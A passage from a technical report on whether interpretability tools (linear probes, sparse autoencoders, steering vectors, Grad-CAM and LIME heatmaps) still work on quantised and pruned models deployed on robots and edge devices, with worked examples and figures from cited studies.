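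A probe trained on x needs a similar correction. Its score, leaving out the constant, is pᵀx. Since x = T⁻¹z,

pᵀx = pᵀT⁻¹z = (T⁻ᵀp)ᵀz

where T⁻ᵀ is the inverse transpose of T. The converted probe is therefore p′ = T⁻ᵀp, and the constant stays the same.

Suppose x = (1, 3) and p = (1, 0), so the probe reads the first number and the true score is 1. Let T be

T = (1/√2) [[1, 1], [1, −1]]

The engine stores z = (4/√2, −2/√2), or about (2.83, −1.41). The unconverted probe returns the first number, 2.83. This T is its own inverse transpose, so p′ is about (0.71, 0.71), and the converted probe returns 0.71 × 2.83 − 0.71 × 1.41 = 1.

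Rounding then adds an error that no conversion can remove. With the 4-bit rule described earlier, the scale is 2.83/7, or about 0.40, and −1.41 lies exactly halfway between two storable values. The converted probe gives 0.86 or 1.14, depending on which way the chip rounds.

Adding a vector v to x has the same effect as adding Tv to z, so a steering vector becomes Tv, not the T⁻ᵀv that the probe's rule would give. The two rules agree for a rotation or reflection, such as the T above, but not when the converter also rescales channels. If the engine stores one channel divided by 10, the probe's weight for that channel must be ten times larger and the steering vector's entry ten times smaller. Using the probe's rule for steering would push that channel 100 times too hard. An SAE needs the probe's rule for its encoder, which reads activations, and the steering rule for its decoder, which writes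 them.

How much of this applies depends on where the transform acts. In a transformer, the network type inside VLAs, each layer reads from and adds to a running vector called the residual stream, a common place to train probes and SAEs. Ho and colleagues' FoldQuantVLA transforms only the inputs to the large matrix multiplications and leaves the residual stream in its original coordinates. A probe on the residual stream therefore needs no conversion, although rounding elsewhere in the model can still change the values it receives.

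FoldQuantVLA mixes channels in blocks of 64 inside those multiplications, which spreads each original neuron's value over 64 stored numbers. This happens inside custom TensorRT operations, so the mixed numbers are hard to read from outside. FoldQuantVLA can also merge a channel's scale into the normalisation layer before a multiplication, so a probe on that layer's output would need to account for the scale.

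Other methods, including QuaRot and SpinQuant, rotate the residual stream itself. This works in many language models because rotation preserves a vector's length, and normalisation depends only on that length once the converter has moved the normalisation's learned gains into the weights that follow. A probe trained on the original residual stream then fails without an error message, because the rotated vector has the same shape and format.

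The developer who converts the model can save T. An analyst who doesn't have it can run both models on the same inputs and fit the matrix that best maps one set of activations to the other. This requires at least as many activation vectors as each vector has dimensions, and in practice many more. The fit may also compensate for some of the quantisation error, making the two models look more alike than they are, so the analyst should test it on inputs not used in the fitting.

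### What to build in before shipping

A manufacturer that wants to use probes, SAEs and steering on a finished product needs to provide at least four things:

1. A way to read activations from at least one useful layer, which the developer selects before compilation.
2. A way to write to that layer, such as the inputs m and c above, with zero as the default.
3. A record of how the engine's tensors correspond to the reference model's, including names, scales and any matrix T.
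4. One engine for both normal use and analysis, archived with its runtime and build settings.

Running only a linear probe requires less, because the probe is a short multiplication that a developer can compile into the engine to output a single score. This suits a small device, but replacing the probe later means refitting or rebuilding the engine. Outputting the activations is more flexible but produces more data. If a VLA processes 600 tokens per call and each token has 2,048 numbers at 16 bits, one layer's activations take about 2.5 megabytes per call, roughly eight times as much as π0.5's two input images. Averaging over the tokens reduces this to 4 kilobytes but loses where in the image a feature occurred.

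An SAE needs the same access to activations and more memory. For the same layer, an encoder with 16,384 features has about 34 million weights, or 67 megabytes at 16 bits. A Jetson AGX Thor can hold that easily, but the AI Camera's sensor can't. Engineers can collect the activations for training the SAE by replaying recorded inputs through the shipped engine on a bench, so they don't need to collect them from working robots.

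Of the three, only steering needs the second item, which the manufacturer should lock on robots in normal use for the security reasons given earlier. A manufacturer can add all of this after shipping by sending out a new engine, but engineers would then have to check that it reproduces the old engine's failures before using it to explain them.

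## Whether internal features survive quantisation

Even when engineers can read activations from an engine, their probes and SAEs may give wrong answers because they were trained on the reference model's activations. Engineers can correct for a change of coordinates if they know the matrix, but rounding discards information.

Consider a neuron with weights (0.70, −0.31, 0.06) and an input of (0.5, 1, 2). The rounding rule given earlier changes its output as follows:

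| Precision | Weights | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.70, −0.31, 0.06 | 0.35 − 0.31 + 0.12 = 0.16 |
| 8 bits | 0.700, −0.309, 0.061 | about 0.163 |
| 4 bits | 0.7, −0.3, 0.1 | 0.35 − 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.25 |

Suppose a feature fires when this output exceeds 0.2. For the same input, the feature is off in the reference model and at 8 bits, but on at 4 bits. Nearly all of the 4-bit error comes from the smallest weight. Rounding it from 0.06 to 0.1 and multiplying by an input of 2 adds 0.08 to the output.

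A feature in a real model depends on thousands of weights in several layers. Many of the rounding errors cancel, because some weights round up and others down, but errors from earlier layers also carry through to later ones. The net effect is hard to calculate in advance, so researchers measure it.

### Comparing features with a fixed SAE

Duan's measurement, mentioned earlier, is the most direct. It covers two language models, Pythia-70M, with 70 million parameters, and Google's Gemma-2-2B, with about 2 billion. For each model, Duan took a published SAE for one layer of the residual stream and used it to convert activations from the reference model and several rounded copies into features. All versions processed the same text, about 200,000 tokens for Pythia and 500,000 for Gemma. Because the SAE stayed the same, any difference between the features comes from the rounding.

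For each feature, Duan computed the Pearson correlation between its values in the two models:

c = Σ(xₜ − x̄)(yₜ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xₜ − x̄)² · Σ(yₜ − ȳ)²)

Here xₜ is the feature's value at token t in the reference model, yₜ is its value in the rounded model, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages. A feature "survives" if c is above 0.9, is "degraded" if c is between 0.5 and 0.9, and "damaged" if c is below 0.5. The percentages cover only active features, which fire on more than 0.1% of tokens in the reference model. Pythia has about 5,700 of these and Gemma about 7,100.

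The table also gives the change in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, so a negative change is an improvement.

| Model and bits | Survived | Degraded | Damaged | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 8 | 98.3% | 1.7% | 0% | +1.0% |
| Pythia, 7 | 86.3% | 13.7% | 0% | +2.3% |
| Pythia, 6 | 62.4% | 36.6% | 1.0% | +14.7% |
| Pythia, 5 | 38.0% | 49.5% | 12.6% | +71.2% |
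| Pythia, 4 | 14.5% | 47.8% | 37.7% | +371.1% |
| Gemma, 8 | 99.1% | 0.9% | 0% | +2.6% |
| Gemma, 7 | 81.3% | 18.7% | 0% | −5.6% |
| Gemma, 6 | 51.3% | 48.7% | 0% | +4.0% |
| Gemma, 5 | 27.7% | 66.4% | 5.9% | +17.7% |
| Gemma, 4 | 12.4% | 32.9% | 54.7% | +46.1% |

Almost every feature survives at 8 bits, but few do at 4 bits. In between, rounding mostly degrades features without destroying them. At 6 bits, nearly half of Gemma's active features fall below 0.9, but none falls below 0.5.

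The percentages depend on the cut-off. For Pythia at 6 bits, 80.1% of features would survive with a cut-off of 0.8, but only 44.4% with 0.95. The measurement seems reliable. When Duan compared the reference model with itself, every correlation was 1, and different samples of text changed the 6-bit survival rate by only one or two percentage points.

The choice of layer matters much more, and the survival rate at one layer is a poor guide to the rate at another. The Pythia figures in the table come from layer 4. At layer 2, 99.95% of active features survived 6-bit rounding and 94.7% survived 5-bit rounding. Duan presents the layer 2 results as a check that the decline also occurs at a second layer, but the difference between the layers is large. One likely reason is that fewer rounded layers come before layer 2, though the two layers also have different SAEs.

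The improvement in Gemma's perplexity at 7 bits should be treated with some caution. Gemma's perplexity before rounding was very high, at 459, partly because the test cut the text into short blocks and the model lost its context at each cut. With overlapping windows it fell to 46, and the 7-bit and 6-bit models then had lower perplexity than the original, by 6.5% and 3.5%. But 46 is still high for a model of this size, so the improvement may depend on how Duan ran the model. Pythia showed no improvement at any precision. It is safer to conclude that perplexity can change by only a few per cent while half of the features degrade.

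### Why strongly firing features last

A simple model explains much of the pattern. Suppose rounding adds an error to a feature's value that is unrelated to the value itself. If the value normally varies with standard deviation σ and the error has standard deviation ε, then

c = 1 / √(1 + ε²/σ²)

For c to exceed 0.9, σ must be at least about 2.1 times ε. A feature with strong peaks easily meets this condition, but one that only fires weakly does not.

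Duan's results fit this account. When Gemma's active features are sorted by their highest value in the reference model, 92% of the top quarter survive at 6 bits, compared with 5% of the bottom quarter. For Pythia the figures are 96% and 13%.

In both models, the features that fire on the most tokens, which are not necessarily those that fire most strongly, are more likely to degrade. Duan combined four statistics from the reference model to predict which features would survive at 6 bits: how rarely a feature fires, its average value, its peak, and the ratio of peak to average. The predictions reached an AUROC of 0.92 for Pythia and 0.97 for Gemma on features left out of the fitting.

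A manufacturer could use such a predictor to choose features for a monitor before quantising the model. But Duan fitted and tested each predictor on features from a single model, using survival results from a rounded copy of that model. It is unclear how well a predictor would work on a model it wasn't fitted on, so the manufacturer would still need to measure survival at least once.

### Evidence from pruned models

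Pruning, which sets some weights to zero, is another way to compress a model. Researchers have studied its effects on SAEs more than those of quantisation. The two methods seem to harm similar features. Duan pruned Pythia and Gemma until their perplexity roughly matched that of the 6-bit versions. Of the features that failed to survive pruning, quantisation or both, 86% in Pythia and 79% in Gemma survived neither.

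Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, trained new SAEs on the original and pruned versions of three language models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. They counted a feature as surviving if it and a feature in the other SAE were each other's closest match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The pruning method Wanda chooses which weights to remove based on their size and the size of the activations they multiply. In Gemma 3 1B, 83.9% of features survived when Wanda removed 20% of the weights, and 17.3% survived when it removed 60%. When the same shares of weights were removed based on size alone, 73.2% and 1.2% survived. As in Duan's study, rarely firing features survived better than frequently firing ones.

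These survival rates look high compared with the fewer than 4% of features that matched when Borobia and colleagues trained two SAEs on the same model from different random seeds. The comparisons between original and pruned models seem to have used the same seed for both SAEs, so the shared starting point may account for some of the matches. Duan's method avoids this problem by never retraining the SAE.

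The pruning studies also tested whether an SAE trained on the original model still works on the compressed one. Borobia and colleagues applied Google's published SAE for Gemma 3 to a copy of the model after Wanda pruning had removed half its weights. The share of variation in the activations that the SAE failed to reproduce rose only from 1.1% to 2.4%, and they conclude that developers can keep using existing SAEs. But the pruned model's perplexity had risen from 64 to about 34,000, so it could no longer predict text. Because the SAE could still reproduce this broken model's activations, good reconstruction is weak evidence that an explanation still holds.

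Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, asked whether retraining the SAE for a compressed model is worthwhile. They tested only pruning, not quantisation, using the Wanda method to remove half the weights of GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B. In the residual stream of one Gemma layer, the original SAE explained 86.7% of the variance in the pruned model's activations, compared with 88.3% for an SAE trained on the pruned model.

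Retraining sometimes made the features less useful. One test measures whether editing SAE features can change one fact, such as which country a city is in, without changing others. For SAEs on the output of a different part of the same layer, the score for a city's country fell from 0.55 to 0.19 after retraining. Gupte and colleagues leave quantised models to future work.

### Probes are sturdier than individual features

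Probes trained on a reference model have still worked well on quantised versions of it. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on Gemma-2-2B and the larger Qwen2.5-7B to recognise four kinds of prompt, such as harmful requests and text containing personal information, then applied them unchanged to modified versions of the models. In 840 cases with 8-bit or 4-bit models, the median loss of AUROC was between 0.002 and 0.006, depending on the type of quantisation. The loss reached 0.05 in only 1.9% of cases, and no probe fell below an AUROC of 0.70.

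This result is compatible with the 12% SAE survival rate at 4 bits because the two studies tested different things. AUROC measures only how well the probes rank prompts, which is a less demanding test than keeping a correlation of 0.9 across all tokens. The probes also detect properties that strongly affect the activations, while many SAE features are weak. Finally, the probe study used established 4-bit methods, which limit rounding errors better than the simple rule in the SAE study.

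Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, measured how far quantisation moves one such direction, the difference between a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average activations for harmful and harmless prompts. Simulated 8-bit rounding left the direction almost unchanged, with a cosine similarity of 0.9999 with the original. At 4 bits the similarity was 0.965, equivalent to a rotation of about 15 degrees.

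A similarity below 1 doesn't prove that the direction moved, since two estimates from different samples of prompts also disagree. Varshney gives a formula for the agreement to expect from sampling alone:

expected cosine ≈ 1 / (1 + 4/κ), where κ = nρ²/d

Here n is the number of prompts of each kind, d is the length of the activation vector, and ρ is the distance between the two averages divided by the typical spread of a single activation value within each group. With n = 89, d = 1,536 and ρ = 61.3, κ is about 218 and the expected cosine is 0.982. When Varshney measured this agreement inside the 4-bit model, it averaged 0.980 and typically varied by 0.005. The observed 0.965 is clearly lower, so the rounding rotated the direction.

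Rotating a feature's direction by 15 degrees during quantisation may do little harm to a probe. In the simplest case, a probe that isn't retrained keeps a share of the signal equal to the cosine of the angle, which is about 97% here. It also picks up some unrelated variation, and how much that matters depends on the model.

A probe's accuracy can hide changes in its verdicts on individual prompts. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) tested three language models in different floating-point formats and with different numbers of prompts processed at once, but didn't quantise the weights to 4 or 8 bits. Across 768 probes, only 0.076% of verdicts changed. The change in accuracy understated the number of changed verdicts by a factor of two to nine, because new errors and new correct verdicts cancelled out.

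Far more verdicts changed once the models began generating text. Small differences in arithmetic sometimes led a model to choose a different word, and it then continued from a different text. After the texts diverged, 12.9% of verdicts changed, compared with 0.12 to 0.15% while the texts were still the same. A robot's closed loop could amplify small differences in the same way.

### Steering a quantised model

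Steering tests can show causal effects as well as correlations. *Steering Under Compression* (Bhandari and Wade, 2026) reports tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters at 16, 8 and 4 bits, with a new steering vector computed at each precision from the same pairs of examples. Cosine similarity with the 16-bit vectors was 0.989 to 0.998 at 8 bits and 0.945 to 0.990 at 4 bits. When steering changed the sentiment of the output by the same amount, it reduced scores on a mathematics test by about as much at 8 bits as at 16. The 4-bit results were too uncertain to show whether this also holds at 4 bits.

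Quantisation harmed one of the models far more than steering did. Before any steering, Mistral-7B answered 54.5% of the mathematics questions correctly at 16 bits and 36.5% at 4 bits. A steering vector that still works after quantisation is of little use if the model's accuracy has fallen that much.

Bhandari and Wade recomputed the vectors, so their experiment doesn't show whether a vector from the reference model would work unchanged. Makarov (2026) tested this in *One Vector or Many?* by steering two models with about 2 billion parameters away from toxic language. For three of the four steering methods, including the usual single vector, the original version and one refitted on the 4-bit model did not differ significantly in any of 18 comparisons. Transferring the original raised toxicity by at most 14% of the level that remained after ordinary steering. With the fourth method, refitting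 made the results worse in four of six comparisons, probably because that method's results vary noticeably from one fit to the next, even at full precision.

These results are encouraging for broad properties such as sentiment and toxicity, but they are weaker evidence about narrow ones, such as a feature for a gripper closing.

### How much of this applies to a robot

None of these experiments used a robot policy, so applying them to a deployed VLA requires several further assumptions.

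The feature survival rates in Duan's SAE study depend partly on the rounding method it simulated. *When Flat Minima Fail* (2026) notes that the study's 8-bit weight rule matches the one in TensorRT and in bitsandbytes, a popular quantisation library. The 8-bit survival rate of about 99% is therefore fairly realistic for weight quantisation. The 4-bit rate of 12% may be too low, because practical 4-bit formats usually give small blocks of weights their own scales, while the simulation used one scale for a whole channel.

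Many accelerators also round the activations, which can change a model's outputs more than rounding the weights does. *The Undetected Damage of Quantization on Retrieval and How to Fix It* (2026) reports tests of models used for search and classification. With 4-bit weights alone, the top search result changed in 20 to 30% of cases. With 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations, it changed in 56 to 60%, and with both at 8 bits, it still changed in just over half. Classifications changed in only 6 to 9% of cases with 8-bit activations.

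Nearest-neighbour search is probably so sensitive because several candidates can be almost equally close, so a tiny error can change their order. Khatri found that a change in 16-bit arithmetic alone replaced some of an activation's nearest neighbours. A robot monitor that looks up the most similar training examples may therefore be less stable than a linear probe. Duan's probe study included 120 cases with both weights and activations at 8 bits, all on one model, and AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in only one of them.

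Even 16-bit arithmetic can fail completely if an activation is larger than the format allows. Khatri found that activations in Gemma-3-4B exceeded 65,504, the maximum value in fp16, a common 16-bit format. Every value recorded from the middle of the network onwards then became "not a number", so a probe had no usable input. The model ran normally in bf16, which also uses 16 bits but covers a much wider range.

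Correlation can also miss changes that matter. If all of a feature's values halve, its correlation can stay at 1, but it will cross a fixed alarm threshold less often. Correlation doesn't show whether the model uses the feature, either. Borobia and colleagues switched off individual features and measured how much the model's predictions changed. The 100 features that had survived pruning best and the 100 that had survived worst had almost the same effect, differing by at most 1.2%. The survival rate therefore doesn't show whether the model has kept the computations it relies on.

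Rounding errors may build up differently in a VLA. The action expert in π0.5 runs ten steps, and errors in each step carry over into the next. A robot maker could repeat Duan's SAE test by running recorded images through both the reference model and the shipped engine, using the same starting noise for each. The test would cover the action expert only if the maker also had an SAE trained on that expert's activations.

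Until such measurements exist, the evidence supports using linear probes on 8-bit models, with a small test to check them. For 4-bit models, a team should check each SAE feature it plans to use.

### What retraining can repair

If a probe or SAE works badly on the deployed model, engineers can adapt it to that model's activations. How much adapting it needs depends on how the rounding changed the activations.

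| Repair | What it requires | What it can fix |
|---|---|---|
| Reset the alarm threshold | Scores from the deployed model, preferably with labels | A constant shift in the scores |
| Map activations back to the reference model's | The same inputs run through both models | Shifts, rotations and changes of scale |
| Retrain the probe | Labelled activations from the deployed model | Any change that leaves the information readable |
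| Retrain the SAE | Many activations, and people to interpret the new features | Features that have moved or changed |

Resetting a probe's threshold takes little effort but often isn't enough. In a simulation by Varshney, a large constant shift reduced a probe's accuracy from 74% to 55% without changing its AUROC, and a new threshold recovered 91% of the lost accuracy. When the signal became weaker relative to the noise, a new threshold recovered only 17 to 37%. Engineers can tell the two problems apart by plotting the deployed model's scores against the reference model's. A shift moves the line through the points up or down, while a weaker signal makes it flatter.

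The neuron in the opening example shows why a threshold can fail. The first input gave 0.16 at full precision and 0.25 at 4 bits. A second input, (0.75, 1, 0), gives 0.215 at full precision and 0.225 at 4 bits. The feature should fire only for the second input, but at 4 bits the first scores higher, so no threshold gives the right answer for both. A retrained probe could separate them if it also read another neuron that responds to the third number in the input.

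Mapping the activations back needs no labels. In the probe study, Duan fitted one map for each combination of model, update and layer, then applied the original probes to the mapped activations. This repaired all 111 probes that needed it, counting a probe as repaired if it recovered at least half of its lost AUROC or got back above 0.70. However, these probes had failed because of fine-tuning (further training on new data), not quantisation.

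Fine-tuning damages probes more often than quantisation does. After fine-tuning, 43 to 54% of probes lost at least 0.05 in AUROC, compared with 1.9% after quantisation. A manufacturer that fine-tunes a robot's policy for a new warehouse should therefore recheck its probes even if the quantisation method stays the same.

Retraining a probe with labels can correct more kinds of change. In 42 cases that Duan checked, again with fine-tuned models, retraining recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. But success with a new probe shows only that the information is still present. *ApexQuant* (2026) tests quantised image encoders with two probes, one retrained at each precision and one kept fixed from the full-precision model. The retrained probe measures what information remains readable, and the fixed one measures whether the encoder still represents it in the same way.

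Engineers can reuse a label such as "the gripper is open" when they replay recorded images through a robot's deployed model, because the label describes the scene. But a label such as "this attempt failed" describes the result of a particular model controlling the arm. If the reference model was in control, the deployed model might have succeeded from the same starting point, so engineers need new attempts with the deployed model to train a failure probe properly.

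Retraining an SAE may also produce different features. Fewer than 4% of features match between SAEs trained with different random seeds, so the old feature descriptions can't simply be reused for the new SAE. Starting the training from the old SAE's weights might preserve more features, but people would still need to check the ones that matter.

Retraining a probe or SAE cannot recover information that the deployed model has lost. If rounding sets every weight that carries a weak signal to zero, the signal never reaches the later layers and cannot be detected there. Engineers would have to read an earlier layer or keep the affected layer at higher precision.

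## Heatmap explanations on edge devices

Unlike probes and SAEs, a heatmap needs no training. An engineer can make one for a camera's classifier from a single photograph of a bicycle and see whether the network relied on the bicycle or on the road behind it. Heatmaps are harder to use on an edge device because some take far more computation than the classification itself, and a quantised model can give a different heatmap from the reference model for the same image.

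### How Grad-CAM and LIME work

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) uses the last convolutional layer of an image network. This layer produces a stack of small grids called feature maps, each of which records where in the image some pattern occurs. Grad-CAM weights each map by how strongly it affects the score of the chosen class:

- weight: αₖ = average of ∂s/∂Aₖ over all positions
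- heatmap = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAₖ)

Here s is the class score and Aₖ is the k-th feature map. Suppose one map has a value of 4 in the top left corner and a weight of 0.5, and another has a value of 2 along the bottom and a weight of −0.25. The weighted sum is 2 in the top left and −0.5 along the bottom. The ReLU sets the −0.5 to 0, so the heatmap marks only the top left corner.

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) treats the model as a black box. It divides the image into segments, makes many copies with randomly chosen segments hidden, and runs the model on every copy. It then fits a simple linear model to the results by choosing b and the β values that minimise

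Σᵢ πᵢ (f(zᵢ) − b − Σⱼ βⱼmᵢⱼ)²

where f(zᵢ) is the model's score for copy i, mᵢⱼ is 1 if segment j is visible in that copy and 0 if it is hidden, and πᵢ gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. The coefficient βⱼ becomes the colour of segment j in the heatmap.

### Passes and memory

Grad-CAM takes one forward pass and a backward pass from the class score to the last convolutional layer. Many classifiers, including ResNet18 and MobileNetV2, don't need the backward pass because they average each feature map and then apply a single linear layer. The class score is s = Σₖ wₖ × mean(Aₖ) + b, where Aₖ is a feature map, wₖ is its weight for that class and b is a constant. The gradient is therefore wₖ/n at each of the map's n positions. Since the weights are already in the model file, a program can compute the heatmap from the feature maps and weights, as the older method CAM does.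 This works on compiled models that can't compute gradients, as long as the developer makes the last feature maps an output of the engine.

Computing a CAM heatmap takes little memory. In *Human-Centered Explainable AI for TinyML Edge Devices*, Dehghani, Thakker and colleagues (2026) budgeted the memory of a microcontroller with 512 kilobytes of working memory. The system takes 64 kilobytes, the program's stack and heap take 64, and a small image classifier takes 200, which leaves 184. They estimate that CAM needs 27.6 kilobytes to store 576 feature maps of 7 by 7 numbers at one byte each. They class Grad-CAM as a method for a host computer only. These figures are calculations for a generic chip, and they did not run the model on a microcontroller.

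LIME needs little extra memory because the device can process the copies one at a time, but it must run the model many times. *Scalable Explainability-as-a-Service (XaaS) for Edge AI Systems* (2026) puts LIME and a related method, SHAP, at more than 1,000 model calls.

 

At that rate, the explanation takes about a thousand times as long as the classification. *A comprehensive evaluation of lightweight deep learning models for tomato disease classification* gives times per image on the processor of a Raspberry Pi 5, from which the cost of 1,000 copies follows:

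| Classifier | One image | 1,000 copies | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3-Small | 9 ms | 9 seconds | 99 MB |
| DenseNet121 | 132 ms | 2.2 minutes | 137 MB |
| ResNet50 | 155 ms | 2.6 minutes | 203 MB |
| VGG16 | 519 ms | 8.6 minutes | 662 MB |

Covering one patch of 16 by 16 pixels at a time in an image of 224 by 224 pixels takes 197 runs, including one for the unaltered image, so it needs about a fifth as much computation.

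A device can also explain only its most important predictions. In *Real-World Deployment and Performance Characterisation of Fog-Based Deep Learning* (2026), a Raspberry Pi 4 forecasts temperatures in a cold chain and runs SHAP only when it predicts a break. Processor use averaged 1.89% in cycles without SHAP and 2.42% in cycles with it, and prediction and explanation together took over 200 milliseconds. The model uses data from only a few sensors, so these figures are of little help in estimating the processor use and time needed to explain predictions from images.

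In *Performance Comparison of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Implementation on Two Edge Devices*, Ćojbašić, Despenić and colleagues (2025) ran Grad-CAM with a small YOLO detector for emergency vehicles on an NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano and on a Raspberry Pi 5 with a Hailo-8L accelerator. The Raspberry Pi was faster at detection alone, but the Jetson was faster once Grad-CAM was added, because the Raspberry Pi had to split the work between the accelerator and the rest of the system. The paper reports only relative speeds. They found the heatmaps clear and relevant on both devices, but judged them by eye.

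### How much rounding changes a heatmap

In *Same Predictions, Different Reasons*, Rabbi, Farabe and Rahman (2026) compared heatmaps from five image classifiers before and after quantisation. They fine-tuned each classifier on two small datasets, one of pizza and steak and one of Bangladeshi vehicles labelled "bike" or "bicycle", then rounded the weights to 8 and 4 bits. The activations stayed in floating point, so the gradients that Grad-CAM needs were still available. Many accelerators also round the activations, which could change the heatmaps further.

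They used three measures of similarity. One is the Pearson correlation between the two heatmaps. Another is SSIM, the structural similarity index, which compares local brightness, contrast and pattern and equals 1 for identical images. The third takes the top 20% of pixels in each heatmap and divides the area they share by the area they cover together. The correlations with the full-precision heatmaps were:

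| Classifier | Grad-CAM, 8 bits | Grad-CAM, 4 bits | LIME, 8 bits | LIME, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 0.977 | 0.975 | 0.987 | 0.984 |
| VGG19 | 0.982 | 0.958 | 0.963 | 0.831 |
| ResNet18 | 0.878 | 0.715 | 0.825 | 0.556 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.811 | 0.748 | 0.384 | 0.284 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.670 | 0.593 | 0.228 | 0.109 |

DenseNet161's heatmaps hardly change, while EfficientNet-B0's LIME heatmaps at 8 bits have little in common with the originals. On a measure of overlap between the top 20% of pixels, DenseNet161 scores 0.799 and EfficientNet-B0 scores 0.143 with LIME at 8 bits, barely better than the score of about 0.11 expected from two random selections.

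EfficientNet-B0's sensitivity is more likely to come from its depthwise convolutions than from compound scaling, the cause Rabbi and colleagues give. Compound scaling is the rule for enlarging networks of the EfficientNet family, and B0 is the base version, before any enlargement. EfficientNet and MobileNetV2 both rely on depthwise convolutions, in which each filter reads a single channel. Such a filter has only 9 or 25 weights, so its rounding errors have less chance to cancel than those in a filter with thousands.

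The title's claim that the predictions stay the same is hard to assess, because Rabbi and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as marginal but give no accuracy figures. In their one illustrated example, EfficientNet-B0's confidence that an image showed a bicycle fell from 0.924 to 0.539 at 8 bits, nearly enough to change the prediction.

They also examined images that a classifier labelled correctly before rounding and wrongly afterwards. For these images, the Grad-CAM heatmaps from before and after rounding to 8 bits had average correlations between −0.63 and −0.05. Rabbi and colleagues conclude that the quantised model was relying on different parts of the image. This may overstate the change, because with only two classes, evidence for one is largely evidence against the other. If each heatmap explained the label its own model chose, a small change in the scores could flip the label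 and nearly reverse the heatmap.

### A different heatmap can still be right

The similarity between the quantised model's heatmap and the original model's shows whether the explanation has changed. A heatmap is faithful if it marks the regions that drive the output of the model it came from, so the quantised model's heatmap can be faithful and still look unlike the original's.

Suppose a classifier's score depends on a wheel, with a weight of 0.34 and an input of 1, and on a frame, with a weight of 0.26 and an input of 1.2. With the 4-bit scale of 0.1 used earlier, both weights round to 0.3:

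| Precision | Wheel | Frame | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.34 | 0.312 | 0.652 |
| 4 bits | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.66 |

The total barely changes, but the frame now matters more than the wheel. A correct heatmap for the quantised model should therefore mark the frame, so the original heatmap, which marks the wheel, is wrong for this model.

Researchers usually test faithfulness by deletion and insertion. In the deletion test, they remove the regions that the heatmap ranks highest, a few at a time, and record how quickly the model's confidence falls. In the insertion test, they start from a blurred image and restore the same regions in order. A faithful heatmap gives a small area under the deletion curve and a large one under the insertion curve, so a bigger gap between the two is better. Rabbi and colleagues found these gaps:

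| Classifier | Grad-CAM: full, 8, 4 bits | LIME: full, 8, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 0.368, 0.368, 0.364 | 0.110, 0.097, 0.092 |
| VGG19 | 0.341, 0.341, 0.337 | 0.425, 0.406, 0.336 |
| ResNet18 | 0.263, 0.266, 0.254 | 0.127, 0.086, 0.086 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.312, 0.332, 0.293 | 0.056, 0.153, 0.125 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.243, 0.309, 0.291 | 0.156, 0.179, 0.141 |

They conclude that rounding leaves faithfulness almost unchanged. That is fair for Grad-CAM, where the only sizeable change is an improvement for EfficientNet-B0, but not for LIME. With LIME, the gap falls by about a fifth for VGG19 at 4 bits and by a third for ResNet18, and it more than doubles for MobileNetV2.

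Rabbi and colleagues recommend DenseNet161 where explanations are critical, because its heatmaps change least. But even at full precision, the gap for its LIME heatmaps is only about a quarter of VGG19's, so they may be stable without being very informative. Dehghani and colleagues tested an extreme case by shrinking CAM heatmaps to a single value and comparing the results for slightly altered versions of each image. A uniform heatmap can't change, so the SSIM was a perfect 1.000, but the faithfulness score was 0.05, compared with 0.94 for ordinary CAM.

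Whether similarity or faithfulness matters more depends on how the heatmap will be used. If experts have approved the reference model's heatmaps, the manufacturer needs the device's heatmaps to be similar, or the approval doesn't carry over. An engineer investigating a device's mistake needs a heatmap that is faithful to the deployed model. If only the reference model can produce heatmaps, the engineer can still run the deletion test on the deployed engine with the reference model's heatmap, since the test needs only inputs and outputs.

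### Separating LIME's randomness from rounding

LIME hides segments at random, so two runs on the same model and image can give different heatmaps. Rabbi and colleagues don't report how well repeated runs agree, which makes the correlation of 0.228 for EfficientNet-B0 hard to interpret. If the runs on the two models use independent random copies, a standard correction for noisy measurements applies:

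observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(r₁r₂)

Here r₁ is the correlation between repeated runs on the reference model, and r₂ is the same correlation for the quantised model. The observed correlation of 0.228 would mean a true correlation of 0.38 if r₁ and r₂ were both 0.6, and 0.24 if both were 0.95.

Grad-CAM uses no random sampling, but its correlation for EfficientNet-B0 also fell, to 0.670. Rounding therefore changes this network's heatmaps, but it is unknown how much of the much larger drop under LIME comes from rounding.

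An experimenter can settle this by running LIME several times on each model and measuring r₁ and r₂. It also helps to hide the same segments in the same copies for both models, because any difference between the heatmaps must then come from the models. The repeated runs are still needed, since both heatmaps would share the same sampling errors and could agree while both were unreliable. Halving the sampling errors takes four times as many copies, which increases the time for MobileNetV3-Small on the Raspberry Pi 5 from 9 seconds to 36.

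### Do quantised models give better heatmaps?

In *Evaluating the Use of Interpretable Quantized Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource-Constrained Deployment*, Rogers, De La Iglesia and Zebin (2023) compared full-precision versions of four compact classifiers with versions rounded to 8 bits, using ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each network, they tested the 2,500 images whose two heatmaps differed most, and found that the rounded versions' heatmaps located objects better.

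After quantisation, the overlap between the region marked by the heatmap and the true box around the object rose by only 0.016 to 0.106 percentage points, from starting values of 27 to 31%. Faithfulness did not consistently improve. Insertion scores fell for three of the four networks, including MobileNetV3, which went from 44.7 to 32.0%. The study's text describes ResNet18's insertion score as higher after quantisation, but its tables show a fall from 10.5 to 9.2%.

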